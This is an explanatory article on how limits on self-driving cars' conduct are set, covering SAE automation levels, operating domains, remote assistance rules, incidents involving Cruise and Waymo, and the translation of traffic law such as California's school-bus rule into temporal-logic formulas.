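# Self-driving cars on public roads: how the limits on their conduct are set, and who should set them

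## What a self-driving car decides, and what is decided for it

A self-driving car is a car whose hardware and software do all of the driving for at least part of a trip, with no person watching the road. Engineers call this hardware and software an automated driving system. Several companies now carry passengers in such cars, mostly as taxis in American and Chinese cities. The cars share the street with cyclists, bus drivers and children who never agreed to take part, so somebody has to decide where the cars may go, how fast they may drive, how close they may come to other people, and what they should do when the traffic rules don't fit the situation on the street.

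In one ordinary case, a driverless taxi is carrying one passenger along a two-lane street, and a stopped delivery van is blocking its lane ahead. The van's hazard lights are flashing and its driver's seat is empty. To pass, the taxi would have to cross a solid centre line, which drivers in many countries ordinarily may not do, and enter the lane for oncoming traffic.

When a stopped van blocks its lane, a self-driving taxi has several decisions to make. It has to judge whether the van is parked or about to move off, and how long to wait before treating it as parked. Going round means crossing the lane line, so the taxi must decide whether a blocked lane is reason enough to cross, how much clear road it needs ahead, how fast to pass, and how much room to leave in case a courier steps out from behind the van. It could also take another street, send a question to staff in a control room, or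 wait while a queue builds up behind it. A human driver makes these decisions in a few seconds, mostly without noticing. In the taxi, software makes the choice on the spot, but people set the range of possible choices earlier, and they did not always do so on purpose.

### The driving task

The usual vocabulary for these decisions comes from *J3016* (2021), a dictionary of driving automation published by SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers. *J3016* divides driving into three layers, following a 1985 paper by J. A. Michon. The strategic layer is the route, including whether to travel, when, where to and by which roads. The tactical layer is the manoeuvre, such as overtaking, changing lanes or choosing a suitable speed. The operational layer is control, the split-second corrections to steering, brake and accelerator that keep a car in its lane or clear of a sudden obstacle.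 For the taxi behind the van, taking another street is a route decision, going round the van is a manoeuvre, and keeping a steady gap from the van's door while passing is control.

SAE International counts only the manoeuvre and control layers as the driving task (its full term is "dynamic driving task"). It lists six parts:

- steering;
- speeding up and slowing down;
- watching the surroundings, which covers detecting, recognising and classifying objects and events and preparing a response;
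- carrying out the response;
- planning manoeuvres;
- making the car noticeable, with lights, horn and signals.

SAE leaves the route out of the definition because it treats the route as the user's decision. The division is less clear in a taxi fleet, where software may also choose the timing, the route and even the next destination. SAE still counts these as the user's decisions, because the software makes them for purposes that the company dispatching the cars has set.

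### Driver assistance and automated driving

The "levels" in news reports and company announcements also come from J3016. A level describes who does which part of the driving task while a given feature is on.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Backup when the system fails or reaches its limits | Works only under set conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Does not apply |
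| 1 | Driver and system share | Driver | Driver | Yes |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Yes |
| 3 | System | System | A person ready to take over | Yes |
| 4 | System | System | System | Yes |
| 5 | System | System | System | No |

The main division is between Levels 2 and 3. At Levels 1 and 2 the car has driver assistance, which SAE calls "driver support". It may steer and brake for long periods, but a human must supervise it and remains the legal driver. From Level 3 upward the car has an automated driving system, and nobody needs to watch the road. The new edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) includes plainer one-line descriptions based on the same distinction. The description of Level 2 includes "continual driver supervision necessary", while the one for Level 4 states that human driving is "not needed to mitigate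 risk".

Level 3 is uncomfortable because the person in the driver's seat may look away but may still have to take over. For example, a Level 3 feature might drive in motorway traffic jams. When the jam clears, or a crash scene blocks the road, the system prompts that person to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds while they do. At Level 4, nobody has to be ready to take over, so the system itself must bring the car to a minimal risk condition when needed. This is a stable stopped state, such as parked on the shoulder with the hazard lights on. A Level 4 system drives itself only within its operating domain, meaning the roads, areas, speeds, weather and times for which the maker designed it. Level 5 would cover any road and conditions that a typically skilled human could reasonably manage.

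The levels describe the intended division of labour between human and machine. People often read them as a score, but they indicate almost nothing about how well a car drives. SAE International states that no test or set of tests can conclusively establish a system's level; the maker assigns it to state what the design is for. Because the level describes the design, a person who falls asleep behind the wheel of a Level 3 car is still, by definition, the one ready to take over, and a Level 4 prototype remains Level 4 even when a test driver sits in it ready to grab the wheel. A Level 4 shuttle on a closed track may have a much easier job than a Level 3 car on open roads in the rain.

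### Sensing, prediction, planning and control

Driving software usually works in four steps. The steps overlap in real systems, and some companies train a single neural network to do several at once, but this outline is accurate enough to show where a limit could go.

Sensing comes first. Cameras, radar and, on many cars, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) feed programs that work out what is around the car and where, such as a stationary van with its hazard lights on and a solid line beside it. Prediction then estimates what everything will do over the next few seconds, including whether the van will pull away and whether the oncoming cyclist will reach the gap first. SAE's list of driving subtasks has no separate entry for prediction, but a car that considered only where things are now would always react too late. Planning generates and compares possible paths, such as waiting,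 edging out or passing, then selects one. Control turns the selected path into steering angle, braking and power.

The whole cycle repeats many times a second, so the taxi keeps revising its decision about the van. It might wait, start to pull out, detect the cyclist and pull back in. Any step in the cycle can contain a limit on the car's conduct. A speed cap in the planner is an obvious one. A less obvious limit, and possibly a more important one, is the threshold in the sensing software for how certain it must be that a shape is a person before the car brakes.

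### Two meanings of autonomy

People commonly call these vehicles "autonomous", but SAE International recommends against the term, partly because it has two meanings. In robotics, it has long described a system with the ability and authority to make decisions independently and self-sufficiently. In law and political theory, it means self-government, the capacity to choose the rules one lives by. A driverless taxi more or less has the first kind of autonomy but not the second.

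British law uses the word in the first sense. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle travels "autonomously" if its equipment controls its motion and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. To count as self-driving, it must also be capable of travelling that way safely and legally in the intended locations and circumstances. In *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK*, the law firm Slaughter and May concludes that "hands off, eyes on" steering should fail the test, since a person is still watching. The statutory definition doesn't always match SAE's levels. A taxi designed for Level 4 keeps that level with a safety driver aboard, but on the Act's wording it isn't travelling autonomously while that driver watches the road ready to step in.

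Driverless fleets still employ remote assistants, staff who answer a car's questions or suggest a path from a distance without steering it. AVSC (2026), an industry consortium affiliated with SAE, describes remote assistance as an important function in running Level 4 and 5 vehicles and has issued guidance on training remote assistants. SAE would call a system that relies on outside help for important functions "cooperative", not autonomous. That seems a fair point about self-sufficiency, but the car is still autonomous in the sense that matters for conduct, because no human directs it from moment to moment.

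A ban on California's freeways illustrates the second meaning. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that in November 2026 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, from freeways until it demonstrates that its cars can safely handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. Before the order, the cars' software had been choosing lanes and speeds on those roads without a driver. Waymo's staff are now working with the DMV to regain access.

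Some cars use a learned planner, software that chooses the path with a neural network trained on driving data instead of hand-written rules. Jacobs's *The global robotaxi rollout is accelerating faster than expected* contrasts the British company Wayve, which trains networks on real-world driving, with developers of rule-based systems. A learned planner does not govern itself, even if it picks up habits that no engineer wrote down. Engineers select the data, set the training objective and judge the result fit to release, and the network cannot accept or refuse any of these choices. But because the network can learn habits that its engineers don't know about, people can set a limit on the car's conduct without knowing what that limit is.

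Engineers may write a limit into the car explicitly, such as a maximum speed or an instruction never to cross a solid line unless certain conditions hold. Anyone with access can read such a limit and argue with it. The system may also learn a limit from data. If the human drivers in the training data routinely passed parked vans with half a metre to spare, the trained planner will tend to do the same, and an outsider can discover this only by testing how the car behaves.

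Some of a car's behavior comes from defaults that nobody examined. Suppose an engineer once entered thirty seconds as the time to wait behind a stationary vehicle, to get a test running, and the number stayed. It is now the company's policy on blocked lanes, although no one there ever discussed it. Waymo's recall of more than 3,000 vehicles, after some drove into standing water, may be a real case. The Los Angeles Times attributes the problem to a software issue without giving details, so it may have been an ordinary bug. It would also fit a system for which nobody had specified how much water is too much. Defaults are the hardest of the three to find in advance, because no document mentions them and no tester thinks to look for them.

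### Who can set a limit

Seven parties can set limits on how a car drives, and several of them usually have a hand in any one manoeuvre.

- The legislature writes the traffic code and the legal definition of a self-driving vehicle.
- The vehicle regulator sets safety requirements and can restrict a fleet, as California's DMV did.
- The city manages its streets, including kerbs, lanes and closures.
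- The police direct traffic on the spot, and their signals can override the road markings.
- The maker determines the system's requirements, its operating domain and its proper use.
- The fleet operator checks that each car is fit for service, dispatches it, authorises trips and provides remote assistance.
- The passenger names the destination and can ask the car to stop.

Regulators also write rules together. A United Nations forum approved the first global technical regulation on automated driving systems in June 2026, according to China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026). The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had asked for public comment on the draft in January. Each signatory country then begins its own process for adopting some or all of the text into national law, and a country that finds it can't do so must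 give notice and explain why, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). China has also issued its own mandatory standard for Level 3 and 4 systems. It takes effect in July 2027 and requires them to drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive human, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*.

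### Who runs driverless services now

The world's robotaxi fleet is still small. The International Energy Agency puts it at about 8,000 vehicles, with commercial services mainly in the United States and China (reported in Dnews, *Ο παγκόσμιος στόλος Robotaxi έφτασε περίπου τα 8.000 οχήματα*, autumn 2026, in Greek).

Waymo leads in the United States. It was offering fully driverless rides in 14 cities by early September 2026, and in late October it announced nearly 250 square miles of new coverage across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). After the freeway order a few weeks later, Waymo kept its cars running on California's surface streets and suspended freeway service in other states too. Its American rivals are much smaller. Tesla has started a small service in Austin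 with its Cybercab, and NHTSA opened an investigation the day after the launch. Amazon's Zoox was giving free rides to selected users in San Francisco and on the Las Vegas Strip at the end of 2025.

In China, Baidu's Apollo Go had provided more than 20 million rides by February 2026, and Pony.ai and WeRide run services in several cities. Chinese companies also operate in Abu Dhabi, Dubai and Doha, according to ABP Live's Hindi-language survey of robotaxi services by country (2026). Europe is further behind. Pony.ai describes its service in Croatia as Europe's first commercial one, though Dnews calls the driverless rides in Zagreb a trial on about 22 kilometres of public road. Uber and Wayve have begun carrying passengers in London, still with a safety driver in the car.

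Driver assistance is far more common than self-driving. The International Energy Agency estimates that about half of the new cars sold worldwide in 2025 had Level 2 systems, which assist a human driver who is still supposed to watch the road. In China, the share among passenger vehicles was 70.5 percent, according to government figures from July 2026.

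## Setting where and when the car may drive itself

A million miles of driving on dry city streets is very little evidence that a car can handle a country road in sleet. A maker therefore defines an operating domain for its system, which sets out the only places and conditions in which the car should drive itself. Within this outermost limit on the car's conduct, the software chooses what to do.

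### Who writes the operating domain

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the terms for approving fully automated vehicles in the EU, lists the conditions a car must be able to recognise: rain and snow, time of day, light, fog and mist, road and lane markings, the category of road and, where it applies, the geographical area. The Commission has since amended the regulation. The UN's new global regulation goes into more detail. According to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the draft also had makers describe speed limits, road conditions, and the traffic and other road users the car would meet.

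Under both texts the maker drafts the limits and public authorities assess them. California works in a similar way. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, explains that makers have had to give the DMV their operating domain since 2018. Before 28 April 2026, if the DMV objected to how a company was operating, it could only suspend or revoke the company's permit. Since then it has also been able to restrict the domain by area, road type, weather or hours, reduce the fleet, or require a person in the car. The maker can then submit data to show that it has fixed the problem and ask the DMV to lift the restriction.

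A weakness of this arrangement is that the company that wants to run the service also drafts the limits on it. An official reviewing the draft can strike out a type of road that looks too difficult, but will have much more trouble noticing a condition the company left out.

### A sample specification

The specification below is an invented example for a taxi service in an American city. A real one would need many more entries. The right-hand column shows whether the car can measure the condition, look it up in a map, or only infer it from other evidence.

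| Condition | Limit | How the car knows |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Mapped streets inside the city boundary | Measured: satellite position, matched to the map |
| Road type | No freeways or unpaved roads | Looked up; wrong if the road has changed |
| Speed | Streets with limits up to 35 mph | Looked up, then checked against signs |
| Hours | 5 a.m. to midnight | Measured: clock |
| Light | Daylight, or working street lamps | Measured: cameras |
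| Rain | Up to 8 mm an hour | Partly measured: a sensor registers drops and software estimates the rate |
| Fog | Car can detect a pedestrian at 60 metres | Inferred from how far off it still detects signs and parked cars |
| Grip | No ice or packed snow | Inferred from temperature and wheel slip |
| Standing water | None deeper than 5 cm | Inferred: the surface hides the road beneath |
| Traffic signals | Working, or dark at isolated junctions | Car detects one dark signal; it infers a wider power cut |
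| Other traffic | Ordinary street traffic, no crowds or emergency scenes | Inferred from what people and vehicles are doing |
| Remote assistance | Staff answer within 20 seconds | Measured: the car times the replies |

Reviewers of a document like this should probably spend most of their time on the inferred rows. A camera can detect water across the road, but five centimetres of water can look much the same as fifty from above. The maker therefore needs a substitute condition that the car can check, such as "no underpasses or creek crossings while a flash flood warning is in force". Such a condition is crude and will keep cars off dry roads on some days, but engineers can test it and officials can understand it.

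### What happens at the edge

Some exits from the operating domain are easy to foresee. If the route crosses the boundary on the map, or the trip would end after midnight, the car should decline the trip. The European regulation requires a car to anticipate such exits as well as detect them. Rain is harder to foresee, and it could pass 8 mm an hour when the taxi is halfway through a trip.

The mildest response is to slow down. A slower car needs less road to stop, so its sensors don't have to reach as far, and a street that was too risky at 35 mph may be manageable at 20. But slowing, especially suddenly, can endanger the people behind. Rear-end collisions made up 58 percent of the crashes that self-driving companies reported to California's DMV from 2018 to 2022, according to the California State Assembly. In 2023, after several such collisions, NHTSA investigated Cruise, General Motors'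 robotaxi company, over its cars' hard braking.

The taxi can also send a question to remote assistance. Staff there can view the street through its cameras and may know something it can't sense, such as that the storm will pass in ten minutes. The taxi also needs a plan in case nobody answers. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, writes that if no one responds, Aurora's driverless trucks carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

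If there is a person at the controls, the system can hand over the driving. A Level 3 car does this while moving. For vehicles that have both a driver's seat and a fully automated mode, the European regulation allows the switch only at a standstill. Most robotaxis have nobody aboard who could take over.

When none of this works, the car must reach a minimal risk condition. Under the European regulation, it should aim to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared, except after a severe failure. It should also aim to stop in the safest possible place given the traffic and the road. From 35 mph, stopping at that rate takes about four seconds and 31 metres. The car must signal what it is doing, for instance with its hazard lights. It may set off again only after its self-checks, or a member of staff, have confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone.

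The phrase "the safest possible place" leaves difficult decisions to the car's maker. For example, the maker has to decide whether a car that can no longer see well should try to reach an empty parking bay 200 metres ahead or stop in its lane.

### When stopping does harm

The European definition of a minimal risk condition mentions only the danger of a crash. But a stationary car can also harm people without touching them, such as a patient in an ambulance stuck behind it. In January 2023 the San Francisco County Transportation Authority wrote to California's utilities regulator about a series of 911 calls over driverless cars blocking traffic. The stops had lasted from minutes to hours and clustered downtown, at intersections and on transit and cycling streets. The problem has continued, and in July 2026 NHTSA wrote to developers about a pattern of driverless cars interfering with police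 and other first responders, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026).

Like any other manoeuvre, stopping is therefore right in some places and wrong in others, and so is the short drive to the kerb that often follows.

On 2 October 2023, in San Francisco, a human driver struck a pedestrian, knocked her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi and fled. The robotaxi stopped, then started to pull over and dragged her 20 feet. California's DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before the dragging began. Cruise never regained permission to run cars without a human driver, and its robotaxi service did not return.

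The car lacked a limit on when it could move again, and no boundary on a map would have prevented what happened. After contact with a person, the car must stay where it is until it, or somebody else, has established where that person is. Pulling over after a light bump is sensible because it clears the lane and moves the passengers away from traffic, but it is about the worst thing the car can do when a person is caught against it.

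The European regulation, which the Commission had adopted a year earlier, might not have set that limit. After a crash, the system must aim to stop and reach a minimal risk condition, and it can't resume normal operation until self-checks or staff confirm that the vehicle is in a safe state. But a lawyer could argue that pulling over is part of reaching the minimal risk condition and so needs no prior confirmation. A self-check could also find the brakes and steering in order without detecting a person under the car.

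On 20 December 2025 a power failure left as many as 130,000 customers in San Francisco without electricity, and Waymo's cars stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing, as Fortune (2025) reported. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars also sometimes sent staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests came in at once that a backlog built up, and some cars stood waiting for an answer. The California State Assembly reports 1,593 stops lasting two minutes or more. Dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes.

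A fleet gets into this state when requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. The number of staff busy at any moment is the number of requests per minute multiplied by the minutes each one takes. Suppose 1,000 cars each send one request an hour, and each request takes a minute. About 17 people are then busy. If a blackout makes each car send one every ten minutes, the same fleet needs 100 people. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 were on duty worldwide two months after the blackout. With 70 people and these invented request rates, the queue would at first grow by 30 cars a minute.

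Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. But it lacked a fleet-wide limit on how many cars may depend on a human answer at the same time, and a rule for what the cars should do once that limit is exceeded. Stanford CIS, the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School, noticed in images of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a blockage may mean moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the staff treat every car as a separate case.

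During the outage Waymo paused its service, directed its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. In the longer term, it plans to give the cars information about regional outages so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes some of the human checks on a night when the streets are unusually confusing. The 7,000 crossings suggest that the software can mostly handle dark junctions, although that figure doesn't separate the crossings that staff had confirmed from the rest.

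On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, detected water on a flooded road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove on, and the flood washed it into Salado Creek, according to Navarro and Clayton's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). No one was hurt. Waymo then recalled 3,791 vehicles. According to the recall documents, quoted in ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026), the car "may slow but not stop" on faster roads when it detects a flooded lane that may be too deep to cross.

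So the sensors had detected the water, but the car responded wrongly. Slowing down is fine for a puddle, but the limit should have stopped the car from entering water of unknown depth. It is less clear why the fault affected faster roads in particular. One guess is that designers are reluctant to let a car stop on a fast road, where the next driver could run into it.

The operating domain also had a gap. FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars* reports that two flash flood warnings were in effect in the San Antonio area that day. Waymo could have used warnings like these to keep its cars off risky roads before any of them reached the water. Its interim remedy is similar, with tighter weather limits and updated maps (NHTSA, 2026). TTNews' *Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident* adds that Waymo limited access to faster roads where flash floods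 might occur. Changing where the cars could go was quicker than changing how they responded to water, and in May 2026 Waymo was still working on a final remedy.

### What remote staff may permit

California's new rules distinguish remote assistants from remote drivers, who perform some or all of the driving task in real time from somewhere other than the driver's seat. An assistant may offer advice, give the car a revised goal, or alert it that it needs to fall back to a minimal risk condition.

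The European regulation allows remote staff to assist the car but not drive it. They may switch the system on or off, request a minimal risk manoeuvre, change the route, or confirm a manoeuvre that the stationary car has proposed. After the car has stopped, they may also have the system move it to a better spot at no more than 6 km/h.

American companies differ in how much control they give remote staff. Waymo's assistants answer requests from the car, which can use or reject their advice. Only its US-based Event Response Team could move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). In a letter that accompanies Interiano's, the shuttle company May Mobility writes that its staff may approve choices that take a vehicle outside its "pre-approved driving behavior". Tesla's staff can take control and drive a car at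 up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey based on answers from seven companies.

All seven assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. His office answers with a finding by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal crash investigator: a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from remote staff. The case exposes a real difficulty with the companies' assurance. A car can reject advice that conflicts with what its sensors detect. It is much less able to reject a wrong answer to a question that it asked because it couldn't settle the matter itself. At that point the assistant's advice works as permission, even though no rule gave the assistant power to permit anything. (German law, by contrast, expressly lets a human release certain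 manoeuvres that would otherwise be unlawful.)

About half of Waymo's assistants work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). No other company in Markey's survey uses staff overseas. Waymo says the typical one-way delay is 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those abroad. A car at 25 mph travels almost three metres in 250 milliseconds. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but delay matters much less when an assistant is telling a stationary car whether a road is closed. The stronger objection to the overseas staff is that they need only a local driving licence, so they may never have been tested on American traffic rules.

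Waymo has about 70 people on duty for a fleet of 3,000, or roughly one for every 43 cars, though not every car is on the road at once. The website Human Progress takes this as proof that the system handles the vast majority of situations alone. It contrasts Waymo with China, where it says regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles before loosening the rule. That seems a fair reading of Waymo's figures for an ordinary day, but an average ratio is a poor guide to a day when hundreds of cars need help at once. The ratio is also hard to judge without knowing how often staff step in, which all seven companies refused to tell Markey.

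### Regulating remote assistance

The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance. Markey, a Democrat, has asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's practices, and Carter (2026), a Republican congressman, has asked the Department of Transportation to look into staff based abroad.

California's April 2026 rules go further, requiring makers to tell the DMV who their remote assistants are and to train them. The assistants must be able to immobilise a car, bring it to a controlled stop and follow first responders' instructions. They need a valid driving licence, but the DMV has confirmed that a foreign one counts. Since 1 July 2026, companies have also had to answer a dedicated emergency phone line within 30 seconds. The legislature ordered such a line in 2024, before the blackout.

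Senate Bill 1246, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, adds to these duties from 1 July 2028. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), requires remote drivers to be in the United States and to hold a licence valid in California, but sets no ratio of staff to cars. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* criticised an earlier version for imposing rigid mandates while the DMV was still finishing its own rules.

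The legislature declares in the act's opening findings that anyone "providing remote input" to a moving car must be in the United States, because distance can add delay. But the act's binding section covers only remote drivers. Waymo's assistants in the Philippines give advice and don't drive, so this wording allows them to keep working there.

The act requires companies to send a technician as soon as they learn that a stranded car is blocking traffic, or when an emergency official asks for one. If a fault disables a large part of a fleet, the company must immediately tell the affected cities where its cars are. A city or county can sue for up to $10,000 for each car that obstructs an emergency for more than 30 minutes after an official requests a technician. Officials can already order a fleet out of an area by message.

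The act's capacity requirements are the part most relevant to the blackout. A company must have enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions that could happen at once, and enough staff to respond immediately to every request. The only exception is for phone network failures outside the company's control. But the company works out that largest number itself, from its own operating domain, hazard analysis and planning. If its planners don't consider a city-wide power cut, the number will be too low, and the company may not find out until one happens.

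## Turning traffic law into rules a machine can check

Inside its operating domain, a self-driving car still has to obey traffic law. Legislatures wrote that law for human drivers, and for the police officers and judges who decide afterwards whether a driver broke it. A fleet covers far too many miles for people to judge every manoeuvre this way, so engineers rewrite traffic rules in logic. These are called formal rules, and a program can decide whether a drive obeyed them.

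A program can check the recording of a finished drive against a formal rule and list the breaches. It can also check a path the car is considering and reject it before the car takes it. In *Predictive Monitoring of Traffic Rules*, Gressenbuch and Althoff apply formal rules to other drivers. They used neural networks to predict when drivers on a highway would break a rule, because a car that assumes everyone will obey is at risk when someone doesn't.

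### From statute to formula

Most of the work comes before anyone writes any logic. A workable procedure has six steps:

1. Collect every provision that binds the driver in the situation. The traffic code alone is rarely enough, since courts may have narrowed or widened its words.
2. Split each provision into a condition (when it applies), a duty (what the driver must do) and any exceptions.
3. Define each term by something the car can measure or look up.
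4. Write the rule in logic.
5. Run it on recorded drives, including some that plainly break the rule.
6. Have a lawyer check the result against the sources.

Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues used much the same method for German motorways in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020). They drew on the German Road Traffic Regulation, court decisions, lawyers' advice and the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a treaty on which many countries base their own codes.

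One of their rules bars a car from passing on the right. If another vehicle is in a lane to the left, the car must not drive faster than that vehicle. But it may go slightly faster if the vehicle on the left is in a queue, slow traffic or a jam. It may also go faster if a broad line separates the two lanes, or if the car is still on the access ramp and traffic on the main carriageway is flowing. Each of these terms needs a definition. A vehicle is in a jam if at least three vehicles ahead of it in its lane are doing 10 km/h or less, and "slightly faster" means by less than 20 km/h.

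Maierhofer and colleagues have lawyers check each rule as a plain sentence before it is translated into logic. This is sensible because lawyers can read sentences, but the numbers are added later. For example, the sentence about a car that cuts in gives the self-driving car "a predefined time" to restore its distance, and the time itself, three seconds, is in a separate list of parameters. A lawyer's approval of the sentence therefore doesn't cover the three seconds. It would be safer to show lawyers each rule again with its numbers filled in, along with a few recorded drives, some that pass the rule and some that fail it.

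### Always, until and within

Ordinary logic, which uses "and", "or", "not" and "if … then", can describe a single moment, such as whether the car is above the speed limit now. Many traffic rules, though, concern the order of events or how long something lasts, and temporal logic adds words for these. *Ensuring Safety at Intelligent Intersections* (2024) gives the example of a car that should always stay in its lane and eventually turn left. "Always", often written G, means at every moment from now on. "Eventually", written F, means at some moment from now on. "A until B", written A U B, means A stays true up to the moment when B becomes true.

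With only these words, engineers can specify the order of events but not their timing. A car that must "eventually" restore its distance after another car cuts in could do so an hour later and still comply. *TR2MTL* (Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke, 2024) therefore uses metric temporal logic, which attaches a time window to each word. "Within three seconds" becomes F with the window [0, 3]. The windows can also cover the past. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, 2022) uses this for stop signs, requiring that any car crossing the stop line has earlier stood still in front of it for three seconds.

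Signal temporal logic works on measured quantities such as speed and distance, and it scores a drive against each rule. The score, called robustness, is positive if the car obeyed the rule and negative if it broke the rule, and its size is the margin. Under a limit of 50 km/h, a drive that peaks at 46 scores +4 and one that peaks at 53 scores −3. "Always" takes the lowest score from any moment of the drive, and "eventually" takes the highest. "And" takes the lower of two scores, "or" takes the higher, and "not" reverses the sign.

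Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), in the survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, consider robustness scores useful for laws with nuanced wording, such as a duty to keep a "sufficient" distance. The scores give engineers a margin to work with, but they measure how far the car's conduct is from a numerical threshold, which somebody has to choose first.

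### The school-bus rule in full

Section 22454 of the California Vehicle Code requires drivers coming from either direction to stop immediately before passing a school bus that has stopped to load or unload schoolchildren and is showing flashing red lights, and a stop arm if it has one. They must not pass the bus until the lights and the arm stop operating. Drivers on a divided or multiple-lane highway need not stop for a bus on the other roadway.

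Some of these words are hard to measure. A camera can't detect that a bus has stopped *for the purpose of* loading children. But section 22112 requires the driver to run the red lights whenever the bus has stopped for that purpose, so a formula can check for the lights instead. A formula that also required a stop arm would miss older buses that lack one, because section 25257 requires the arm only on buses built since September 1992.

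The formula needs two yes-or-no facts and one measurement:

- *bus* is true while a school bus stands ahead on a roadway where the duty applies;
- *red* is true while its red lights are flashing;
- *g* is the gap in metres between the car's front bumper and the nearer end of the bus, which falls to zero as the car draws level and then turns negative.

$$G\big((\text{bus} \wedge \text{red} \wedge g > 0) \Rightarrow (g > 0 \;\; W \;\; \neg\text{red})\big)$$

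The formula means that whenever the car has not yet reached a stopped school bus whose red lights are flashing, it must stay short of the bus until the lights stop flashing. The symbol ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and ⇒ means "if … then". W is a weaker form of "until" that doesn't require the lights ever to go off. With the ordinary "until", U, a recording that ended while the lights were still flashing would count as a breach.

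The condition *g* > 0 on the left exempts a car that was already alongside the bus when the lights came on. The formula has no separate command to stop, because a car that must stay short of the bus will have to stop if the lights flash for long enough.

A California Highway Patrol manual describes the duty a little differently. Once stopped, the driver "shall not proceed" until the lights and arm cease operation, with no mention of proceeding *past the bus*. On that reading the car may not even creep forward behind the bus. This takes a second formula, in which *v* is the speed in metres per second and *stopped* becomes true once the car has come to rest:

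$$G\big((\text{bus} \wedge \text{red} \wedge \text{stopped}) \Rightarrow (v < 0.1 \;\; W \;\; \neg\text{red})\big)$$

The 0.1 allows for measurement error. In the invented drive below, the car brakes gently, stops five metres short, creeps forward two metres and waits.

| Time (s) | Red lights | Speed (m/s) | Gap to bus (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Off | 10 | 40 |
| 1 | Flashing | 10 | 30 |
| 4 | Flashing | 4 | 9 |
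| 6 | Flashing | 0 | 5 |
| 10 | Flashing | 1 | 3.5 |
| 12 | Flashing | 0 | 3 |
| 14 | Off | 1 | 2.5 |

The drive's score on the first formula is the smallest gap while the lights were flashing, which is +3 metres. Its score on the second is 0.1 minus the creeping speed of 1 metre per second, which is −0.9 metres per second. The drive therefore obeys the statute as worded but breaks the manual's version of it. More data won't settle which formula is right, so the engineer has to ask a lawyer.

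Under the first formula, a car can also break the rule without having done anything wrong. Suppose the lights come on when the car is 10 metres away and travelling at 10 metres per second. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, it needs 12.5 metres to stop. The duty as worded makes no exception for this. Maierhofer and colleagues faced a similar problem with yellow traffic lights, and their rule applies only if the car can stop without braking harder than 4 metres per second squared. An engineer could use the same exception here if a lawyer agrees. It would be better to slow the car as soon as it detects the bus's amber lights. On buses that have them, the driver must switch them on 200 feet before the stop.

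### When a correct formula is useless

The formula takes the values of *bus*, *red* and *g* as given, but in a real car they come from sensing software, which can be wrong.

Flashing lights are dark about half the time. If the software reports *red* as true only while a lamp is lit, the duty to stay short of the bus lapses in every dark half-second, and a car whose bumper draws level with the bus during one of them still satisfies the formula. The usual fix is to keep *red* true for, say, a second and a half after the last flash. This makes the car wait slightly too long at every bus, which seems acceptable. But if a passing truck hides the lights for two seconds, the same error occurs. The car should treat the lights as off only when it has a clear view of them and detects no flash for a few seconds.

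Missing a bus is worse, because the log won't show the violation. If the software classifies the bus as a delivery truck, *bus* is false, the condition never applies, and the formula holds no matter what the car does. The car can drive past the children and the log will still show perfect compliance. A mistaken answer from remote staff could have the same effect if the software took it as proof that the lights were off. So nobody should test the rule using only the car's own data. The test also needs an independent record of where the school buses were, such as labels people add to the video or data from the buses themselves.

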